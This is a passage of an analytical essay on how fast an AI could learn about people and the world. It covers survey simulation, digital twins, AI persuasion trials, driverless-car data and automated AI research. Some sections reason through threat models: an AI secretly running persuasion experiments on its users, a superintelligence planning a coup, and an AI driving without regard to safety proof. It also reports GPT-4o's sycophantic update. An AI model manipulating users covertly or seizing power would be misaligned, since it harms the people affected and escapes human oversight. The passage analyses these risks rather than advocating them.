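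A formula with four variables did nearly as well, and almost 13,000 further variables added very little. The four were the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and a measurement, taken when the child was nine, of the outcome being predicted or something close to it.

The pattern of mistakes suggests that today's AI would not do much better, even though machine learning has improved a great deal since 2017. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they all failed on the same families. They might all have missed something in the records, but it seems more likely that the records did not contain the information needed to predict the outcomes.

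### Why the predictions were weak

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went to ask the families. They interviewed 73 people from 40 families, and deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the winning program predicted. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

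expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people with identical records. Learning error is the gap between the program's prediction and the true average for those people. Suppose the grades of children with identical records have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the program's prediction is 0.3 away from their true average. The typical error is √(0.6² + 0.3²), or about 0.67. A perfect learner would remove the 0.3 but still typically be wrong by 0.6, an improvement of 11%.

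Some of the irreducible error came from events after the records ended. Bella was a happy child with two employed parents, but then her father died, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Charles attended an online school. During the term that the survey asked about, he moved his lessons to the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned the basement and his grades recovered. His records stopped when he was nine, so no intelligence could have predicted the move to the basement from them.

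Other causes existed at the time, but nobody had recorded them properly. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. She averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. That answer could not show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. Hennessey averaged 1.25, but the program had predicted 2.71.

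The teams also had too few families to learn from. If each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible combinations of answers, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and considered only their separate effects and the effects of pairs, the teams would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families. A superintelligence with a better prior might know which of those numbers to ignore, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that human experts know this.

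More data would help only to a limited extent, because adding families reduces only the learning error, while adding variables reduces the irreducible error but makes learning harder. We also can't work out from interviews with 40 families how much of the total error each cause explains. But Lundberg and colleagues suspect that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, are an exception. Frequent new observations are more useful here than further analysis of old ones, since an AI that stayed in touch with Bella would have heard about her father's death soon after it happened and could have changed its forecast.

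Groups are much easier to predict than individuals, because individual differences partly cancel out in an average. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average for 1,000 similar children will usually be within about 0.02 of the average for a very large group of such children, however unpredictable each child is.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Social scientists have started using language models in place of survey respondents, a practice they call silicon sampling. They describe an imaginary person to the model, prompt it to answer a question as that person would, and record the output.

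The most impressive result appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. In a typical survey experiment, one group reads a message, another group reads something else, and both then answer the same question. The team gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, the materials of each experiment and profiles of fictional participants that listed their age, sex, race, education, party and political outlook. The team then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.91 after an adjustment for random error in the experiments, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026). An early version of the *Nature* paper reported similar accuracy for experiments that were still unpublished, so the accuracy was not simply due to memorised results.

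GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at estimating how well they worked. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that it overestimated effects by a factor of about two. taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a German news report, adds that human forecasters exaggerate too. It also reports that GPT-4 became much less accurate when the team tested it on 15 large studies with field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. Poor ranking outside surveys is a more serious problem than a constant factor of two, which would be easy to correct.

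If someone writes 100 messages whose real effects follow a bell curve, the best will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. Picking the message with the best forecast should yield a gain of 2.5 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between forecasts and real effects. With a correlation of 0.91, the gain is about 2.3, nearly the full benefit of testing all 100 messages on real people. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only 0.75. The ability to rank messages can also do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off Covid-19 vaccines, and Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among them.

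Other studies of averages give some encouraging results. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, in which simulated answers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people's own repeated answers do. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* covers a study in which the model made its forecasts months before anyone filled in the questionnaire.

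The results are weaker outside the United States. When researchers simulated the European Social Survey without telling the model where respondents lived, its country averages were uncorrelated with the real ones. Naming the country raised the typical correlation to 0.52. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports that a regional average calculated from the survey's own data predicted the country averages better, and that the model captured almost none of the differences between individuals within a country. A superintelligence might learn much more from the written record than GPT-4 did, but some groups have left very little writing to learn from.

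### Centaur and its critics

A different approach is to train a model on the results of psychology experiments. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama, an open language model, on about ten million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2025, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialized models did, and it still predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments.

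Critics have disputed the team's presentation of Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's choices does not show that the model makes them the way people do.

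Someone who only wants to predict or manipulate people might not care whether a model has learned the mechanism behind human behaviour, because a model without one can be very useful as long as the new situation resembles the old ones. But the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law suggests that such a model may fail when circumstances change. A catastrophe would be a large change, and Centaur has already had trouble with a smaller one in an experiment on digital twins.

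### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given a lot of information about one real person and instructed to answer as that person would. Investors recently put $100 million into a company that builds digital twins. The company grew out of a study that made twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a large national survey, the twins matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

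Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Each twin drew on one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, reasoning, money and politics. Answering them had taken each person nearly two and a half hours. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. The table compares the full twins with models given less information.

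| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Only 14 facts such as age, income and party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers score 0.629, so 75% is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher than whom. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the differences between people. The most that twins could account for is somewhat below 100%, because people do not answer consistently themselves, but these twins were far below that.

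The interview study had reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. That is an easier test, because a model with no information about a person can still predict that they rate honesty above cheating.

Newer models did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1, though they think this may be because Centaur's underlying Llama model is weaker or because the new questions were unlike its training data.

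The twins' answers also varied too little, with less variation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins showed more knowledge, better reasoning, and more trust in other people and technology than their human counterparts did. In one study, people tended to accept whatever option was preselected, but the twins did not. When the team tested the twins on a famous experiment about the same habit, the twins showed it strongly, presumably because the model's training data included descriptions of that experiment.

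Averages were also inaccurate: the average twin differed from the average person by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from asking eight to ten random people. One reason GPT-4 could still forecast survey experiments so well is that comparisons cancel a constant bias. If simulated people rate technology ten points too highly whichever message they read, the difference in average ratings between the two messages is still correct.

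*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) also notes that a simulation can predict people's answers to individual questions well and still misrepresent how their attitudes go together. A simulated electorate might contain the right number of people who want lower taxes and the right number who want stricter borders, but the wrong number who want both. A politician building a coalition would need to know how many want both.

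An AI trying to manipulate a particular person would therefore learn little from a file of survey answers. But it could talk to the person, which would give it new evidence every few seconds and let it drop any argument that wasn't working.

### 77,000 conversations about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

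The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by almost 12 points on average. Conversations shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

The team then compared ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
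| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Open models choose the most promising of 12 or more replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference between them came from the later stages of training, when developers adjust how a model behaves. The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change the person's mind most. A small model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the team used these predictions to choose its replies.

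Information about the person made hardly any difference to persuasion, which fits the weak results for digital twins. Psychological techniques such as appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Making many factual claims did work, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The team checked 466,769 of the claims with an AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% of them accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every advantage at once would have a persuasive effect of nearly 16 points, and more than 26 among people who disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods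 seem to be a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use real evidence.

These results all come from paid surveys. Participants could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, so they were not taking part only for the money. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a machine, and think there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

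### How quickly an AI could learn to persuade

The three experiments took a little over five months, and the conversations from the first were the training data for the second. That is no faster than the six rounds of protein experiments at Ginkgo. But each conversation lasts nine minutes, and much of the five months presumably went on recruiting people, training models and analyzing results. An AI that already had users could avoid most of this.

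It would need a lot of them to find small improvements. Suppose half of the public supports a policy, and someone wants to know whether message A produces more support than message B. The random error in the difference between two groups of n people is √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the level of support. As in the formula for medical trials, the true difference d has to be 2.8 times this error, so

people per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × 2.8² / d²

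For a difference of one percentage point, this is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.0001, or about 39,200 people in each group. A university would struggle to pay for that many. If an AI service had a billion users, and one in a hundred of them discussed a suitable subject and gave an opinion on a particular day, it would receive ten million answers that day.

| Difference to detect | People per group | Comparisons per day |
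|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 392 | 12,755 |
| 3 points | 4,356 | 1,148 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 128 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 1 |

If the service also knew each person's opinion beforehand, it would need fewer people. With a correlation of 0.8 between opinions before and after seeing a message, it would need 36% as many, or about 14,000 per group to detect a one-point difference. Some useless messages would seem to work by chance, but the service could retest the apparent winners the next day.

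The A-Lab, by comparison, managed about 21 experiments a day. A round of persuasion experiments could take a day from design to result, so ten rounds would take less than two weeks. The AI could also start with good candidates, since even GPT-4 could rank messages without testing them. In this field, an AI could therefore learn a great deal before anyone had studied what it was doing. However, it would learn which words change an answer given immediately afterwards, which is not quite the same as learning what changes someone's mind.

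### When quick approval misleads

In April 2025, OpenAI discovered how misleading users' immediate reactions can be. It had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. Automated tests of the update generally looked good, and a small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users.

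OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

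A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the error was systematic. People like being agreed with, so thumbs-up ratings consistently overstate the value of flattering answers. Better reasoning might have helped, because the testers had already noticed a problem and people's liking for flattery was well known.

But OpenAI also corrected its mistake very quickly. It found the problem within three days of the release, whereas the harm from the drugs for irregular heartbeats took years to discover. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and flattery is visible in a single conversation. If the update had instead made people more dependent on the model over a year, three days of use would have revealed very little.

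The same problem would slow down an AI that was learning to persuade. Most of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had gone after a month, and the message that wins the most agreement today may not be the one with the most lasting effect. The AI would have to wait a month to find out which effects last that long, so ten successive rounds of testing would take ten months instead of ten days. It could shorten this by checking once how well the immediate effect predicts the lasting one. It is harder to discover whether people vote differently, because elections are years apart and ballots are secret.

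### People who notice, and events that rarely happen

People, unlike protons, can change their behavior when they know they are being studied. They also change as they gain experience. In 1994, about 44% of the people who saw one of the first banner advertisements on the web clicked on it. Click rates later fell to well below 1% as the novelty wore off and people learned to ignore banners. An AI's knowledge of persuasion would go out of date in a similar way, and faster if people found out that it was experimenting on them. They might stop using the service, or distrust even its honest arguments. The AI could run new experiments to update its knowledge, but keeping them secret would limit how many it could run and how openly it could measure the results.

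Some of the behavior that matters most in catastrophe scenarios is collective, and knowing what people think on average may not be enough to predict it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic explanation in 1978, using riots, and it applies equally well to bank runs. In a bank with 100 depositors, one might withdraw her money whatever happens, another once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The first withdrawal then sets off the second, the second sets off the third, and the bank eventually loses every depositor. But if the second depositor waited for two withdrawals instead of one, only the first would take out her money.

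The two groups of depositors are so similar that no ordinary survey could distinguish them. People also don't know exactly how much panic they would need to see before they joined in. Simulated depositors would be a poor substitute, because a run depends on how much people differ, and digital twins differ too little and behave too sensibly. We can learn the answer quickly from a real run. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. But each bank can fail only once, and the surviving banks and their regulators learn from each failure.

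Coups are rarer still. Political scientists have counted roughly 500 attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. Suppose an AI is testing whether some tactic, such as seizing the television station first, raises the chance of success from about 50% to 60%. By the formula for opinions, it would need 392 coups with the tactic and 392 without it, a total of 784, which is more than have been attempted since 1950. The attempts also took place in very different countries and decades, and the plotters did not choose their tactics at random.

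A superintelligence could learn from letters, trials and memoirs why particular coups failed, as well as which ones succeeded. It could also practice the separate steps, such as winning over one officer, many more times than it could attempt a whole coup. People have seized power without running any experiments, so a lack of trials would not make it impossible for an AI to do the same. But it would have to act with far less certainty about whether its plan would work than it could have about the wording of an advertisement.

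## Learning to drive: how much data people and machines need

Teenagers often learn to drive within months, while companies have worked on self-driving cars for more than twenty years. Some people cite this as evidence that AI needs thousands or even millions of times more data than people do. If so, an AI might have to wait for far more observations than a person would to learn a new subject.

### Patel's figures

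The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that machines need far more data than people to learn. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training. For language, he assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person gets by adulthood, and 200 trillion is a million times.

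The driving comparison depends heavily on which data we count. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. At 25 miles an hour, that takes about 11 million hours, only about 120 times as long as the teenager has been awake. Tesla's software has driven 10 billion miles under its customers' supervision, which at the same speed is more than 4,000 times as long. Both companies keep collecting data after their cars can drive, so these figures don't show how much they needed. Newly licensed teenagers also crash far more often per mile than experienced adults, so 20 hours of practice does not produce a very safe driver.

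### What people know before the first lesson

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager starts the first driving lesson already knowing how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do, while an untrained network has to learn this from scratch.

The post cites an experiment that measured how much such knowledge helps. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a computer game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. Players got no instructions. The team then changed how things looked but not the layout or rules, and had 120 people play each version.

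| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the team more than doubled the pay.

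On a simpler game, the team compared people with a learning program. People needed about 3,000 inputs when they could recognize the pictures and 6,500 when they could not. The program needed about 4 million either way, so hiding the pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even then, the players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves left. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it does not show that prior knowledge explains the whole difference.

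Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another of the team's games, people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed the hidden rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Some human knowledge may come from evolution, but Patel argues that our DNA has too little room for it. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits per letter (Patel counts 3 gigabytes), while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a large trained network in our DNA, but it could have stored useful drives and rules for learning, which take much less space. The LessWrong post gives curiosity as an example. Game-playing programs beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known set after improvements that included a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

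Children also learn from what they see, and the post estimates that their eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. That is roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. However, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, points out that most of this input is repetitive. And people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else. So vision probably explains little of why people can learn a language from 200 million words, though it matters more for driving.

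Patel's best argument is about learning after the basic training. An educated person can learn another programming language without 100 professors, but developers who want to add a skill to a trained model pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules, and the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. The LessWrong post answers that a trained model can often use a new notation after seeing one example in its prompt. Both descriptions are accurate, because a model learns quickly from its prompt but does not keep the lesson unless someone trains the model on it or the model saves notes. An AI working on one scientific problem for a few days might need only its prompt and notes.

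### Practice in the imagination

The post also suggests that people learn efficiently because they can practice in their heads. AI can do something similar by first learning to predict what happens in an environment and then practicing using those predictions. A program called Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the real game during training. Another program, EfficientZero V2, practiced each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours. It beat the human score on 15 of them, but on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

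Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's data ignores the teenager's earlier life. But nobody has an algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. Byrnes argues that if one existed, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

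The post's author replied that such a system might be too large for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much bigger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied real driving. It would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current hardware. Two years is much less than a teenager's life, but hundreds of times more driving than a teenager needs to learn. Byrnes's point stands until someone builds such a system.

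Byrnes also objects to leaving imagined practice out of the count. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that number if all but 100 had taken place "in its head". A person can't take in much else while imagining a chess game. This is a good objection to the post's comparison between AI and brains, but it matters less for how fast an AI could learn about the world, since imagined games require only computing power. Byrnes accepts that imagined practice helps when computing power is plentiful and data are scarce. The main limit is that an AI can practice only what its model of the world represents accurately.

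### Would a bigger model need much less data?

The human brain has over 100 trillion connections between its cells, while today's largest models are thought to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Larger models learn more from each example, so perhaps people need less data simply because their brains are bigger. Patel answers this with a formula that a DeepMind team fitted in 2022 to more than 400 language models, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

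loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. In the original fit, α was 0.3392 and β was 0.2849.

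If a developer has divided a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and data, how much less data would an infinitely large model need to reach the same loss?

1. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model 1% larger with 1% less data costs the same. If the division is already the best one, this swap neither helps nor hurts. That requires α × (size term) = β × (data term).
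2. The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.84, times the data term.
3. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.84 times its old value without raising the loss.
4. Since the data term is proportional to 1/Dᵝ, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of 1.84^(1/β), which is about 8.5.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants give a factor of 7.1, which Patel rounds to about 10. Both figures are far smaller than the gap of 50,000.

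But the factor is larger for models that are small relative to their training data, which companies often train because they are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the original constants give a factor of almost 80 and the corrected ones about 170. Even then, an infinitely large model would need around 90 to 190 billion tokens, at least 450 times what a person hears and reads.

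Self-driving cars may be an extreme case of this. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 32 billion parameters, so the company may be using extra data to make up for a small network. But we don't know whether driving follows the same formula, or how many parameters correspond to one connection in the brain.

The calculation also takes a formula fitted to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and extends it to infinite size. *Skaling* (2026) tests a rival formula that usually predicts the performance of larger models better, with about a third of the error on one dataset. More importantly, the calculation assumes current training methods. Training on the same text four times already works almost as well as training on four times as much text, and automated research might find a much more efficient learner. So Patel has shown that size alone is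 unlikely to close the gap, but not that the gap is permanent. The formula also doesn't describe how quickly a trained model learns from examples in its prompt.

### How companies taught cars to drive

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. By the spring of 2026, its cars were driving another million miles about every two days.

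Self-driving cars drive many more miles in simulation than on roads. Waymo's simulator, based on a Google DeepMind system called Genie 3, generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would record. The company trains its software on billions of simulated miles. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructions like these provide new information from old accidents if the simulated cars and people behave realistically.

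By September 2026 Waymo had over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to the French news report *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Clubic). It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). In California, its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September and drove nearly half of their recent miles empty, according to state regulator's figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October, Waymo (2026) announced that it was adding almost 250 square miles to its service areas.

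Waymo reports that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar city streets. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes. It also found that Waymo's total crash rate was 68% lower, though 4% higher in Austin. The age of human-driven cars seems to explain only a little of the difference. Critics object that the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment, but a study that Waymo helped to write found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven cars.

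In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in the development of self-driving cars. Better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which improves the software. This loop took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round compared with the last. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in a few hours because it could lose any number of games without hurting anyone.

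In a recent example, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report. In the early years, though, safety was probably not the only obstacle. With the algorithm that Byrnes describes, developers would have built much better first cars and could have expanded sooner.

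### How many miles show that a car is safer?

Serious crashes are too rare for anyone to learn from them quickly. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are in a serious crash about once every 5 million miles. At that rate, someone who drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime has about a one in six chance of being in one. People must therefore learn to avoid such crashes mostly without experiencing them, which is more evidence that they already know a lot when they start learning to drive.

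Deaths are rarer still. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the American rate for the first half of 2026 as 1.02 per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e⁻ʳⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, we need that chance to be no more than 5%, so

miles without a death = 3.0 / r

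At a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles, this is 294 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than twelve years to drive that far.

Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car and fell, and another car hit and killed him. If we count this death regardless of fault, the required distance rises to 465 million miles.

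The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than cars involved in fatal crashes. If two cars drive 100 million miles each and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200 million miles, but each car has been in one fatal crash per 100 million. A fair test has to count the same thing for human and automated drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

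The calculation so far assumes a perfect or nearly perfect record. For a car that reduces the death rate by a share x, we can use the same standard as for medical trials, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Human drivers would have to cause about

((1.96 + 0.84 × √(1 − x)) / x)²

deaths over the same distance. The last column of the table assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's recent pace.

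| Reduction in deaths | Deaths with human drivers | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 184 | 18 billion | 87 years |
| 50% | 26 | 2.6 billion | 12 years |
| 80% | 8.5 | 0.8 billion | 4 years |

As with vaccines, a large effect is much quicker to prove than a small one. Developers can also use serious injuries as a proxy for deaths, since they are far more common. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and Waymo's cars were in about three. This is strong evidence of safer driving, although a new kind of software fault could still cause rare, deadly crashes. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so some of those miles were driven by versions it no longer uses.

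More cars would shorten the wait. A million cars driving 294 miles each could cover 294 million miles in a day. But if their software were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, about 30 people would die that day. A superintelligence might design a much better driver and test it thoroughly in simulation. That would justify a larger first trial, but regulators would need some reason to trust the simulation.

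Examiners license teenagers without this kind of proof. Twenty hours of practice and a short test provide almost no evidence about a teenager's risk of a fatal crash, but examiners know from a century of experience roughly how dangerous new human drivers are. They have no such experience with a new kind of machine. An AI whose only goal was to get a truck to its destination wouldn't need the proof, and would have to drive only about as well as a newly licensed teenager.

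## AI research inside a data centre

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. They can test a new training method by training one small model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. This may take only hours and doesn't require heating a furnace or recruiting patients, though training a full-size model still takes weeks or months. If AI systems could do this research themselves, each improvement would help them find the next one. A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up like this, in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more hardware.

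Such a speed-up could also reduce how much an AI needs to observe. Leading models train on tens of thousands of times more text than a person hears or reads by adulthood, but researchers might find training methods that need far less. Some people therefore expect an AI to become a very good learner inside a data centre and then master most other subjects within months.

### How well AI does AI research now

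OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for starting them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. It adds that OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the central ideas behind its latest models, although one said that an agent had supplied key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

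*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, using eight research problems such as selecting training data for a language model. Human and AI competitors described the experiments they wanted and read the results, while the same AI program wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one processor for up to 40 hours, running one experiment at a time. At least two of the 24 human experts tried each problem, and the comparison used the best expert attempt on each.

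Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert got in 40 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' attempts cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

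The models' final scores have risen less dramatically, doubling relative to the expert's about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right, because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining the last few points, a model that finishes only slightly ahead may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

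Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final entries. Every component was already in the published literature. The same was true of the human entries, so 40 hours on one processor may be too little for real invention. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger comparison, which included 936 studies that AI agents produced over 12 weeks after people chose the broad themes. Only 20% of these introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 89% of recent human papers, though the agents' work scored higher for rigor.

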